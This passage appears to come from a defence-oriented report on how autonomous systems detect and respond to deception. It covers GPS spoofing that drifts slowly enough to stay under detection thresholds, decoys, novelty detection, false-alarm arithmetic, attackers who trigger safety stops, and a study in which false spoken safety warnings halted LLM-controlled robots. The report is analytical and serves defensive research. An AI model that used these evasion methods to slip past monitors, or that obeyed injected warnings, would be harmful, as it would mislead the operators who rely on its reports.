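Suppose the enemy wants to push a vehicle a distance D off course by adding a false drift of μ per observation. This takes D/μ observations. By the simple estimate, the CUSUM test takes about 18.4/μ² observations to raise the alarm. Halving the drift therefore doubles the time the enemy needs but quadruples the time to detection. If the enemy has enough time, it can always push the vehicle the full distance before the alarm by keeping μ below about 18.4/D.

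In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys used spoofing to steer a 65-metre yacht off its route in the Mediterranean, with the help of its crew. Spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals so that a receiver calculates a false position. They describe the experiment in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*.

A ship's compass and speed log show how it moves through the water, and GPS shows how it moves over the ground. Navigators attribute the difference to wind and current. The spoofer added a false sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second to the GPS position, which looked like the effect of a current. The captain steered to correct for it, and each correction took the yacht further from its planned route while the display showed it near that route.

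Bhatti and Humphreys afterwards ran the recorded data through a detector that compared the GPS position with a prediction every 250 seconds. At a drift of 0.5 metres per second, the yacht was 200 metres off its route in about seven minutes. That was long enough for only one or two tests, and the detector gave no alarm in that time. When they raised the drift to 2 metres per second, the detector gave the alarm before the yacht was 700 metres off in four runs out of five. All five runs used the same recording, with the tests starting at different moments, so they don't count as five separate voyages.

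Testing more often wouldn't have solved the problem. Over a short interval, ordinary errors hide a slow drift, while over a long one the attack may finish between tests. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated that even with the best interval, the worst-case attack would push a ship past the 200-metre limit unnoticed about 90% of the time. For a ship that could safely stray 7 kilometres, the risk was close to zero. A wide margin gives the defender time to notice the attack, but there is little time in a harbour approach or a narrow air corridor.

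The spoofer also can't make the drift too slow, or the ship will reach port before it reaches the rocks. The yacht used civil GPS, whose signals anyone can imitate using published documents. Military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable, which makes them harder to spoof, but a drone built from commercial parts may have only a civil receiver.

### Checking sources against each other

The yacht's detector already compared sources, but compass and engine speed can't measure the current, so a false current was consistent with both. A radar echo from a known headland would be much stronger evidence. It fixes the ship's actual position, so the disagreement with GPS grows with every minute of drift instead of staying at half a metre per second. However, Bhatti and Humphreys point out that charts and radar often line up so badly that crews don't trust the comparison.

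Aircraft and land vehicles can use inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't rely on radio signals that a spoofer could forge. The system uses them to predict the next position the satellite receiver should report, and raises an alarm if the reported position differs by too much for too long. This method is limited because inertial errors build up over time, and faster in cheap sensors. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) reviews earlier detectors that used this method. One needed 15 seconds to catch a false drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position was about 75 metres out. Another, which used low-cost sensors in a ground vehicle, took three minutes.

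A second source helps reveal deception only if the same deception doesn't affect it. Since the 1990s ships have routinely carried spare GPS units, which protect against a broken receiver but not against a false signal that both units pick up. *Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) calculates positions separately from different groups of satellites, ground-based wireless signals and onboard sensors, then checks how well they agree. Its theoretical analysis finds that detection is feasible only when the number of groups free of false data exceeds a threshold. Similarly, if three websites copy one forgery, a decision-support system that counts them as three independent sources will rate the false claim as more likely to be true than if it had found only one.

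An independent sensor can help identify a decoy that a thermal camera can't distinguish from a real tank. Suppose there is one heated dummy for every tank, so the thermal image leaves the odds that an object is a tank at 1 to 1. If a microphone or radio receiver picks up signs of a crew at 80% of real tanks and 10% of dummies (invented figures), a positive reading multiplies the odds by 80/10, to 8 to 1, and raises the chance that the object is a tank from 50% to 89%. The enemy can respond by adding a loudspeaker or transmitter to the dummy, but each extra signature costs money and has to be consistent with the others. The reflectors in Russia's decoy drones, for instance, imitate an armed drone only on radar.

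### Predicting what the opponent should do

A decoy may look like a real weapon but behave differently. For example, a launcher that never moves, transmits or fires when an aircraft comes within range is behaving unusually for a launcher. To detect such differences, a system needs a model of how the opponent behaves and a way to measure how far events depart from it.

DARPA funded work on this problem through its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) explains that some teams devised novelties and others built agents (software that chooses its own actions) to cope with them. An agent had to detect that something had changed, work out what, and adjust. The programme sorted novelties into eight levels. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military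 Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) matches each level to a simple simulated mission in which an AI agent flies a fighter jet against an ammunition store guarded by two surface-to-air missile launchers.

| Level | What is new | Examples in the fighter mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things with no will of their own | A town or embassy near the target that the jet must not hit |
| 2. Agents | Actors and their capabilities | Missiles with a longer range; more launchers |
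| 3. Actions | What other actors can do | A launcher becomes mobile, or turns out to be a decoy |
| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between things | A launcher stands closer to a protected site; a sensor breaks and sends nothing |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another | A launcher moves towards the jet; a sensor sends false data |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everyone | A no-fire zone; a delay between the order to fire and the shot |
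| 7. Goals | What other actors want | The launchers now hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| 8. Events | Changes that no actor's deliberate action causes | An enemy fighter appears halfway through |

Novelty at a higher level isn't necessarily harder to detect. Some examples also fit their categories poorly, since an enemy fighter presumably appears because someone sent it. The list is most useful for showing how much an OOD score on a camera image leaves out. A missile with a longer range may look exactly like the old one until it hits something. In the fighter mission Chadwick and colleagues describe, an agent without novelty detection doesn't detect the longer range and keeps sending aircraft that get shot down.

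*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski et al., 2024) describes an agent, tested in military simulators, that checks whether its model of the mission is still accurate. The model includes the range of each enemy missile, how much damage a target can take, and where the bad weather is. The agent uses it to plan an attack and predict how the battle should end, for example with the target destroyed and both aircraft home. After the battle, the agent measures the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes, giving more weight to a lost aircraft than to a slightly wrong estimate of damage. If the total passes a threshold, the agent treats its model as out of date.

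The researchers ran campaigns of 20 battles, introducing one novelty at a random point in each campaign. In the more realistic simulator, the agent detected every new protected site, longer-range missile and toughened target, and 94% of cases of severe weather. The false alarm rate was 22% in the missile campaign, 17% in the target campaign and zero in the other two. After the missiles gained range, 64% of aircraft survived, compared with none for an otherwise identical agent that never revised its model.

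These are the best measured results for novelty detection in a military setting, but they slightly overstate how well the method works. The agent learned about the protected sites from a news report, so it didn't have to detect them. It detected most of the other changes only after a battle had gone wrong, sometimes with an aircraft lost, because it compares outcomes only afterwards. The tests also left out the levels of actions and interactions, where Chadwick and colleagues place decoy launchers and sensors that send false data. The agent has shown that it can detect a stronger enemy or a storm, but it hasn't been tested against an enemy that tries to deceive it.

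The agent also confused causes, sometimes concluding that the ground missiles had gained range when new enemy jets had shot down its aircraft. It then planned a wider route around the missiles, which by luck avoided the jets too. An opponent who knew how the agent tends to respond could exploit the same kind of mistake to cause a worse outcome.

Models of the opponent also go wrong when real forces stop behaving as expected. Chadwick and colleagues describe NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian missile units unexpectedly limited their radar emissions, and ground fire forced allied aircraft to fly higher than planned, where they had trouble locating targets. A system that treated radar silence as a sign of a decoy would have mistaken real launchers for decoys.

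### Most alarms may be false

Suppose that a system screens 10,000 contacts and that 1% of them, or 100, are deceptive. A good detector with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of these. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest contacts, that adds 495 false alarms. Of the 590 alarms, only 95 are real, or about 16%. In general, if the deceptive share is p,

P(deceptive | alarm) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

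False alarms matter so much here because genuine contacts are so common. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, roughly what Chao and colleagues recorded in two of their campaigns, fewer than 5% of alarms would be correct even if the detector missed nothing. (Their rates are per battle, not per contact, so the comparison is loose.) False alarms also reduced how often the adaptive agent destroyed the target in those campaigns. Before any novelty appeared, the agent that never revised its model destroyed the target every time, while the adaptive agent did so in 78% and 83% of battles. The shortfalls equal its false-alarm rates of 22% and 17%.

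The enemy sets p here, whereas no opponent sets how common a disease is in medical testing. If the enemy uses decoys for one contact in a thousand, only about 2% of alarms are real, and operators soon learn to ignore them. If it then raises the share to 10% on the day of an attack, 68% of alarms are real, but by then the operators have stopped looking. The enemy also influences the 95% by choosing whichever trick the detector handles worst.

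By this arithmetic, the best remedy is a second, independent check. If the system acts only when two such detectors both flag a contact, and their errors are unrelated, it catches 90 of the 100 deceptive contacts and wrongly flags about 25 honest ones, so about 78% of its alarms are real. Two detectors that use the same camera image tend to make the same mistakes, so pairing them helps much less.

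Engineers can also make a detector less sensitive. Doctor and colleagues describe an autonomous underwater vehicle whose software had worked in simulation. In the open sea, noise in the sensor readings made the software report discrepancies constantly, and the vehicle risked endlessly replanning its route while it drifted. Its developers fixed this by treating a range of similar readings as one state. That was sensible for a research vehicle, but an enemy could exploit it, because any deception that stays within the range no longer counts as a discrepancy.

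### Attack or malfunction?

In June 1995, soon after the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The unit on the bridge switched to estimating the position from compass and speed, and nobody noticed. Bhatti and Humphreys recount how the crew misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and ran aground near Nantucket, 31 kilometres off track. A careful spoofer would show a crew the same thing, a believable position that slowly goes wrong.

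Chadwick and colleagues do not try to separate deception from malfunction. Their example of a sensor that sends false data covers one that "breaks or becomes compromised". This is reasonable for detection, because a broken sensor and a compromised one can send identical data. Comparing satellite and inertial positions has the same ambiguity. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of defences for phones, notes that the gap between the two positions also widens when satellite signals are weak or bounce off buildings. A drone flying down a city street could therefore trigger a spoofing alarm with no spoofer present, and a spoofer could choose that street because operators expect poor signals there.

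Bhatti and Humphreys build on decades of engineering work on fault detection but warn that "fraud is different from faults". A fault follows some physical pattern and doesn't change in response to the test, whereas an attacker can study the alarm's threshold and stay just below it, or copy the symptoms of a familiar breakdown so that the crew sends for a technician. An alarm tuned to the usual statistics of broken sensors may therefore work well for years and then fail against the first opponent who understands it.

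Some evidence favours one explanation over the other. Counterfeit satellite signals from one transmitter all arrive from the same direction, while real signals come from satellites spread across the sky. A receiver with two antennas can measure this difference, and Bhatti and Humphreys consider the method an especially promising defence for ships, which have room for the equipment. Comparing errors across a force also helps. Cables come loose one at a time, so if six drones from different batches all drift east over the same valley, an attack is the more likely cause. The defender has much less evidence when an enemy spoofs a single drone slowly and in bad weather.

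## What should a system do when it suspects deception?

After an alarm, a system can carry on, look again, stop using a sensor, limit what it does next, pass the decision to a person, or stop. The drawbacks of each response depend on whether the alarm is real or false, and the enemy can influence how often the alarm goes off.

### From carrying on to stopping

Suppose the drone with the thermal camera has found what looks like a tank, and its detector raises an alarm about possible deception. If the alarm is false, as most alarms may be, carrying on does no harm. If it is real, carrying on is more harmful when the next step is a strike, which can't be undone, than when it is a map entry, which an analyst can correct.

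The drone can instead lower the probability it reports, say from 95% to 60%, so that the contact no longer passes the threshold for an attack, and circle back for another look. The second look takes time and fuel, keeps the drone within range of air defences for longer, and helps only if the deception fails from the new angle. An outline painted on concrete will look flat from the side, but a good inflatable with a heater inside may look real from every angle. An enemy who sees the drone turn back can also learn what the detector reacted to.

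If the system suspects one sensor, it can stop using it. A drone that discards its satellite position has to navigate by inertial sensors, whose errors build up. A constant error b in the measured acceleration puts the position out by about ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, roughly a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. Dropping the sensor therefore works for a few minutes but not for a long flight. An enemy who can't falsify the drone's position unnoticed may still gain if the interference makes the drone discard a good signal until it lands. When only two sources disagree, the system also can't tell from their disagreement alone which one is false.

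Restricting what the system may do is often a better compromise. The drone keeps flying and recording but may not nominate targets, or may nominate only types that it rarely confuses with civilian vehicles. This narrows the operating envelope without changing the model, and a reconnaissance flight keeps most of its value. The drawback is that anyone can gain protection by triggering the restriction. If the system may no longer nominate striped trucks, for example, painting stripes on a truck protects it even when the detector notices the stripes.

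### Stopping can be what the enemy wants

A driverless car can usually stop when its software is uncertain. A stationary car on a quiet street rarely hurts anyone, and a technician can retrieve it. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco used this precaution to disable driverless cars. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how they placed a traffic cone on a car's bonnet, which kept the car still until somebody removed the cone. According to the local news site Mission Local, the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency. The protesters did this without access to the software and without tricking a car into doing anything dangerous.

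In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for weaknesses of this kind. They wrote a program that places ordinary objects, such as parked bicycles and cardboard boxes, around a simulated vehicle and checks whether it stops needlessly. The program places nothing directly in the vehicle's path, where stopping would be correct. It found nine flaws in three planning programs from two open-source driving systems, and seven of them could make the vehicle stop permanently. One planner added a 40-centimetre margin to every obstacle and treated the lane as blocked if the remaining gap was narrower than the vehicle, so boxes lying entirely off an empty road could stop it.

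Developers may have fixed those flaws since, but they still have the same reason to lean towards caution. A crash can ruin a company, while a needless stop only annoys people. Sofia and colleagues note that halting outside the tested conditions suits many civilian systems, but that in defence inaction can itself be a mission failure. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) describes convoys with some or all vehicles unmanned, which puts fewer soldiers at risk. If such vehicles stopped at every doubtful obstacle, an enemy planning an ambush could choose where the convoy halted.

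Robots that take spoken instructions have a similar weakness. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested four AI models as the controller of a household robot and found that false safety warnings could halt it. Telling the models to distrust such warnings reduced the halts but also made them respond less to real hazards. Some of the halts were replaced by other disruptions, such as needless alerts that would tire out the people answering them. Steinberg and Gal conclude that engineers should change the design instead of the instructions, so that unverified speech doesn't go straight to the model that chooses the robot's actions.

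If a deception detector's alarm stops the system, making the detector more sensitive makes the system harder to fool, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to disable the system by setting off the alarm.

### A game against an enemy who can set off the alarm

Game theory offers a way to choose a response when the enemy will exploit any fixed rule. Suppose an alarm has gone off, either because the enemy has prepared a real deception or because it triggered the alarm with something harmless. The system can continue its mission or withdraw. The losses below are invented.

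| | The contact is deceptive | Something harmless provoked the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 0 |
| Withdraw | 2 | 4 |

Withdrawing costs more in the harmless case because the system gives up a mission that would have succeeded.

If the system always continues, the enemy will always deceive it, at a cost of 10. If it always withdraws, the enemy only has to provoke alarms, at a cost of 4 each time. Now let the system continue with probability p, in a way the enemy can't predict. Its expected cost is then:

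against a deception: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

against a harmless provocation: 0p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p

The two expected losses are equal when p = 1/6, at about 3.3. A system that continues one time in six therefore has the same expected loss whether the enemy deceives or bluffs. The enemy's best mixture is to deceive one time in three and bluff otherwise. Although two alarms in three are then bluffs, the system should still withdraw five times in six, because a real deception does so much damage.

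*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) applies a related idea to a real vehicle. If a vehicle always gives way, pedestrians learn to step in front of it and it makes no progress. The test vehicle therefore became more likely to slow down as a pedestrian approached, but there was always some chance that it would not. In the experiment, 27 people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times, with its speed limited to 0.2 metres per second and a passenger ready to cut the power. The pedestrians gave way more readily as the distance closed, much as the theory predicts.

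The trial doesn't show how much the unpredictability helped, because it didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and wouldn't have pushed so hard without an emergency stop. People who know that a machine has a guaranteed stop may well try to trigger it.

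Randomising is much harder to defend when "continue" means "fire". Suppose the enemy has made a civilian bus look like a troop carrier. A system that followed the one-in-six rule would sometimes attack a contact that its own detector had flagged as doubtful, and the commander would have to explain that the system had used a random number to decide whether to fire. The calculation also includes only harm to the system's own side, unless someone adds the passengers' deaths to the table.

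Adding them nearly removes the case for randomising. If the cost of continuing against a deceptive contact rises from 10 to 1,000, the best probability of continuing falls to 1 in 501, and the expected cost is 3.99, compared with at most 4 for always withdrawing. A rule against ever firing on doubtful contacts is therefore almost as good on average, and it doesn't leave any strike to chance.

With other harms, the answer shifts the opposite way. Suppose an air-defence system suspects that an incoming missile is a decoy. Firing does 1 unit of harm if the missile is a decoy and none if it is real. Holding fire does no harm if the missile is a decoy and 50 units if it is real. The best mixture of the two is to fire about 98% of the time. If interceptors run short, the system should fire less often, because each wasted shot then does far more than 1 unit of harm. Using up interceptors is presumably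 one purpose of the unarmed drones in Russia's attacks.

A second look can beat both fixed rules and the random one. Suppose it adds a loss of 1 and always reveals the truth. In the original game, the system would then withdraw from real deceptions at a total loss of 3 and continue past harmless provocations at a total loss of 1. Its worst-case loss is 3, compared with 3.3 for randomising. Real second looks are imperfect, but this comparison is a reason to fund an independent sensor before a cleverer rule for acting in doubt.

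### Handing the decision to a person

Handing the decision to a person seems a natural response to suspected deception, since a person can think about a doubtful contact and take responsibility for the answer. But this works only if the person can be reached, has time to look, and has information that the enemy hasn't corrupted.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested the first two conditions, though no enemy was involved. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests caused a backlog that left some cars waiting in streets that were already jammed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage also knocked out mobile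 networks, which exposed the danger of cars losing contact with their remote helpers. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some cars were blocking one another. Helpers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each one separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without asking for help. That is reasonable for a power cut, which isn't disguised as something else. But a military system that learned to ask for help less often would be easier to deceive.

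A simple queue shows how quickly handover can break down. Suppose one operator takes 30 seconds on average to check an alarm, and so can handle μ = 120 an hour. If alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, the average time from alarm to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. At 60 alarms an hour, that is one minute. An enemy who raises the rate by 80%, to 108 an hour, can increase the wait to five minutes. At 120 an hour, the queue grows without limit. The wait is also longer if the alarms come in bursts, as they did in San Francisco.

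Remote help can also make things worse. Wan and colleagues mention a Waymo car that got stuck among traffic cones and called its remote operators twice. The operators' advice aggravated the problem, and Waymo had to send people to the car.

Even a person who answers in time may trust the machine too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice to a wrong answer after first choosing the right one in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% among 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include trials where the AI was right. For trials where it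 was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. Cadets may differ from other young people in other ways, and the public took the test three years earlier, in nine countries. The cadets also weren't under fire when they took the test.

The study reports that the opposite mistake was far more common. Cadets failed to switch to correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The cadet figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's and there was nothing to change. It contains 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 one would expect from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure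 can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But people do sometimes reject correct information. In their account of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew overrode the ship's combat system when it had identified the aircraft correctly.

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), participants saw the AI's opinion at the same time as the object they had to judge, whereas the cadets had seen the aircraft before they heard the advice. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched the ground from a simulated drone in poor light. A coloured marker around each object showed whether the AI judged it to be a target, and participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own judgement. They knew that the AI could be wrong.

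Baker and colleagues then combined the answers into simulated groups of eight. The majority was right 99% of the time when the marker was correct, but only 42.6% of the time when it was wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin. A vote corrects mistakes that people make independently, but here the same marker had misled most of them. Asking people how sure they were didn't solve the problem either, because even their most confident answers were right only about 58% of the time.

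The two experiments suggest that an operator should judge the raw image before seeing the machine's label, but the comparison is loose because the tasks, light and participants all differed. Judging the image first doesn't help if the deception is in the image itself. A heated dummy that the detector classifies as a tank will probably look like a tank to an operator watching the same thermal video. The operator then needs evidence the enemy hasn't altered, such as a radio intercept, an older photograph of the place or a call to a unit nearby.

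Better AI may make human supervision harder. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on earlier work to argue that people supervise a system least well when it is most reliable, because their attention drifts and their skills fade while they only watch a display. The cadets' answers are consistent with this. They changed their minds after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% from one still in testing. It is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but an enemy who deceives that system benefits from the trust.

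### When the link is gone

Jamming can cut the operator off from the system entirely. In an August 2026 white paper, Sofia and colleagues propose that a system continuously assess its own connectivity and confidence, and switch to a pre-set fallback when human control lapses. The fallback would be bounded and cautious by default, and would return control to the operator as soon as connectivity or confidence recovers. They also want autonomous systems to be able to abort a mission on their own when communications fail.

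Before take-off, people might set the drone's bounds as a time limit, an area and a list of permitted actions. After losing its link, the drone could keep recording along its approved route for ten minutes without attacking anything, then fly home. This loses less of the mission than stopping immediately, and it doesn't require the drone to make a new kind of decision when nobody can check it.

The enemy still chooses when the fallback begins. If a weapon had more freedom to pick targets after losing its link, an enemy could jam the link and then show the weapon a decoy. Forbidding attacks without a link prevents this, but jamming then protects the enemy's vehicles for as long as it lasts. That is usually easier to accept where civilians may be present. An enemy may also learn a drone's route home and wait along it. Randomising is useful here and does no harm, because planners can approve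 several safe routes and have the drone pick one at random.

If the system returns control to the operator as soon as the link recovers, an enemy could switch a jammer on and off to force a handover every few seconds. Each time, the operator would take over having missed what happened in between. Designers could require the link to hold for, say, 30 seconds and be authenticated before the operator takes over, but this would slow the response when the recovery is real.

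A system has less reason to resume normal operation when it regains confidence in its readings than when it regains a lost link. When a spoofer first interferes with a satellite receiver, the readings may jump about and raise the alarm, but they may become smooth again once the false signal has taken over completely. A drone that resumed normal operation then would be navigating by the false signal. It should first confirm its position from a source the spoofer can't reach, such as a landmark it recognises on the ground.

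## How can a system learn an enemy's new behaviour?

A fallback gets a system through one mission, but an enemy can repeat the trick on the next. To do better the next time, the system has to be updated offline between missions or learn online during them.

### Between missions or during them

| | Offline update | Online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Seconds to minutes |
| Data | Recordings from many systems, which people select and label | Whatever one system meets, usually without labels |
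| Computing power | Servers on a base or in a data centre | The chip on board |
| Chance to test | Before installation | Little or none before the change takes effect |

Only online learning, which updates the model during use, can respond to a trick that appears halfway through a mission. But the system seldom receives correct answers to learn from, so some methods train the model on its own answers. Suppose a detector gives an enemy truck in unfamiliar paint a 70% chance of being civilian. Training on "civilian" as the correct answer raises that probability, so each similar truck makes the detector more confident in the same mistake.

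Small drones also lack the hardware to train a model in flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian attack drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which would take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Its maker stresses how different the onboard AI is from the AI that runs in data centres. Training on an image needs roughly three times the computation of classifying it, and much more memory.

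Limited hardware is less of an obstacle to offline updates. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, partly because engineers can retrain such models quickly and run them on cheap chips. People still have to adapt the models. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War listed modifying a drone's model and training it for new environments among the jobs operators still do.

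In the Australian Army Journal article *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues argue for concentrating on adaptation between engagements, and call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". They want armies to treat the ability to change a machine between missions as a capability in its own right, with its own specialists, data links and authority to make limited changes. They point out that Australian soldiers may improvise their tactics but generally can't alter their equipment's software without going through the manufacturer or the procurement system. They offer little evidence that adaptation during contact is unrealistic, and the claim fits camera drones better than it fits jammers.

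### One update from start to finish

Suppose the drone with the thermal camera starts to miss trucks because their crews have hung insulating nets over them. Somebody first has to notice the failure. A missed truck produces no alert, so this happens only when an analyst watches the raw video or a patrol runs into a column that the drone has just flown over. If the drone saves only the images in which it detected something, it discards the ones engineers need. Saving a random sample of everything the camera records would avoid this.

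Engineers then collect pictures of netted trucks from other drones, at other angles and in other weather. Ukraine has unusually rich training material. A weapons expert told the BBC that developers had trained the Hornet attack drone on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Private firms can train models on the defence ministry's battlefield data without the data leaving the ministry's control (DroneXL, 2026). DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* adds that one collection, of airborne targets, covers different weather, times of day and sensors. Such an archive helps with everything except the nets, because all the old footage shows trucks without them.

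Analysts then have to label the images. At 20 seconds an image, 3,000 images take one person about 17 hours, or ten people less than two. Identifying an object may take longer than drawing a box around it, since a warm shape under a net could be a supply truck or a farmer's trailer. If analysts guess, the model will learn to reproduce their guesses.

Engineers usually retrain the existing model on a mix of new and old images, because a model trained only on netted trucks can lose some of its ability to recognise bare ones.

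Regression tests look for that kind of loss. Engineers run the old and new models on the stored test images and compare the results for each condition. To show with 95% confidence that the new model misses no more than 1 vehicle in 100, they need about 300 independent examples with no misses (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Doing this for each combination of twelve vehicle types and two seasons would take 7,200 images, which a computer can process in minutes if they were already collected for the original approval. The netted trucks need a separate test set, from days and places that the training images don't cover. It should include netted civilian vehicles, to check whether the model has learned to treat anything under a net as military.

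A small model can be installed quickly, since a 20-megabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send over a weak link of 100 kilobits per second. Before installation, an authority has to decide whether the old approval still covers the new version. Units should keep the previous version so they can go back to it, and headquarters has to know which version each drone carries. West and colleagues warn that units which arrange their own fixes with outside technicians may skip quality checks and end up with drones that no longer work the same way.

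They also cite the Marines who fooled a DARPA sensor as a reason to retrain quickly, saying the same tricks would have worked less well once engineers had retrained the model on the missed detections. That is probably true, but a retrained model might recognise a cardboard box with legs and still miss a new trick, such as a person under a blanket.

### How long updates take

West and colleagues propose a target of 24 to 72 hours for an army to produce, check and distribute an update. In their one wartime example, from mid-2022, new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers worked with volunteer engineers, who retrained the model on fresh images, and a software patch restored detection "within days". West and colleagues don't give the number of days or explain how anyone measured the recovery.

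The documented adaptation times for 2025 and 2026 are for whole drones. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russia changing its Geran attack drone in response to battlefield experience in weeks rather than years. The US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also quotes a figure of weeks for new Ukrainian designs to go from prototype to the front. Retraining a model should be faster than redesigning an airframe, but nobody seems to have published a measured time for retraining. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that public AI models, retrained on combat data, raised Ukrainian drones' chances of hitting a target three- or fourfold. That figure measures the benefit of putting AI on the drones at all, not how quickly engineers can respond to a particular trick.

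How fast an update needs to be depends on how often the enemy changes disguise. If the enemy adopts a new disguise every T days and an update takes U days, the detector works for a share 1 − U/T of the time, assuming that each disguise defeats it completely until the update arrives. A three-day update gives 90% against an enemy who changes disguise once a month, 40% against one who changes every five days, and 0% against one who changes every three. Russia may already have switched some of its striped trucks to swirls, which suggests that painted disguises change towards the fast end of that range.

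### Radars that keep a mode for the war

Electronic warfare has dealt with this problem for longer than any other field. A radar sends pulses and detects their echoes. An aircraft under threat measures the pulses' frequency, length and spacing, looks them up in a library of known radars, and uses the jamming technique listed for the matching radar. For example, if the library lists a radar as sending a pulse every 1,000 microseconds, the jammer can predict the next pulse and time a false echo to match.

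The library can contain only signals that somebody has recorded. Armed forces therefore avoid using some of their radars' settings, called war reserve modes, in peacetime. A radar that has spaced its pulses evenly for years might switch to irregular spacing and a different frequency when a war begins. The jammer then finds no match, or finds a wrong one and sends false echoes at the wrong moments. But crews can't practise with a reserve mode where others might listen, its designers can't test it against the enemy's real jammers, and the enemy can record it the first time it is used.

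Analysts then update the system offline by studying the recording, devising a countermeasure and sending out a new library. Australia has a joint unit that routinely does this for its aircraft, and West and colleagues propose copying it for robots. However, the update takes days, and until it arrives aircraft have to fly against a radar they can't jam properly.

DARPA tried to close that gap with online adaptation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) reported that the agency's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme asked industry for ways to counter radars with unknown behaviour. DARPA divides the task into four steps: isolating the unknown radar's signal from other signals in the air, working out what threat the radar poses, creating and sending a countermeasure, and judging from the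 radar's visible behaviour whether the countermeasure worked. A sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), set out to do the same against radio communications.

The last step provides fairly prompt feedback, which the camera drone lacks. If a radar that was tracking the aircraft goes back to searching the sky, the jamming has probably worked. Suppose a jammer has 20 techniques to try, each trial takes two seconds, and exactly one technique works. The jammer will find it after 21 seconds on average and 40 at worst. That is much faster than a library update, but too slow if a missile arrives in 15 seconds.

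Paul Tilghman, who managed both programmes, argued in *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, from the military communications and electronics association AFCEA, that jamming is a good use for autonomous AI because the system isn't controlling a lethal weapon and can correct a bad decision almost at once. The argument holds for the harm a jammer does to others, but it is weaker for the crew who depend on the jammer, since their aircraft may not survive several wrong guesses.

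Few results are public. *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016), an announcement by the contractor, BAE Systems, says that the company's ARC system had characterised and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, where the simulated threat reacts to the jamming. The company planned to go on to the most advanced radars in the American inventory, under a contract worth $35.5 million in total. In the late 2010s, Tilghman predicted that the technology would be available in five to ten years but wouldn't discuss schedules or test methods.

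That period is now ending, and no public source establishes that a jammer in service invents countermeasures in flight. Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* quotes an industry specialist who says that Block 2 of a US Navy shipboard system, SEWIP, is designed to deal with adaptive radars. A system can do that with well-chosen fixed rules, so the statement doesn't show that SEWIP invents countermeasures. The lack of public evidence is hard to interpret, because a force that had such a jammer would have good reason to hide it. Even tests against American radars couldn't fully settle the question, because the reserve modes that matter most are the enemy's.

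### A warning threshold that updates itself

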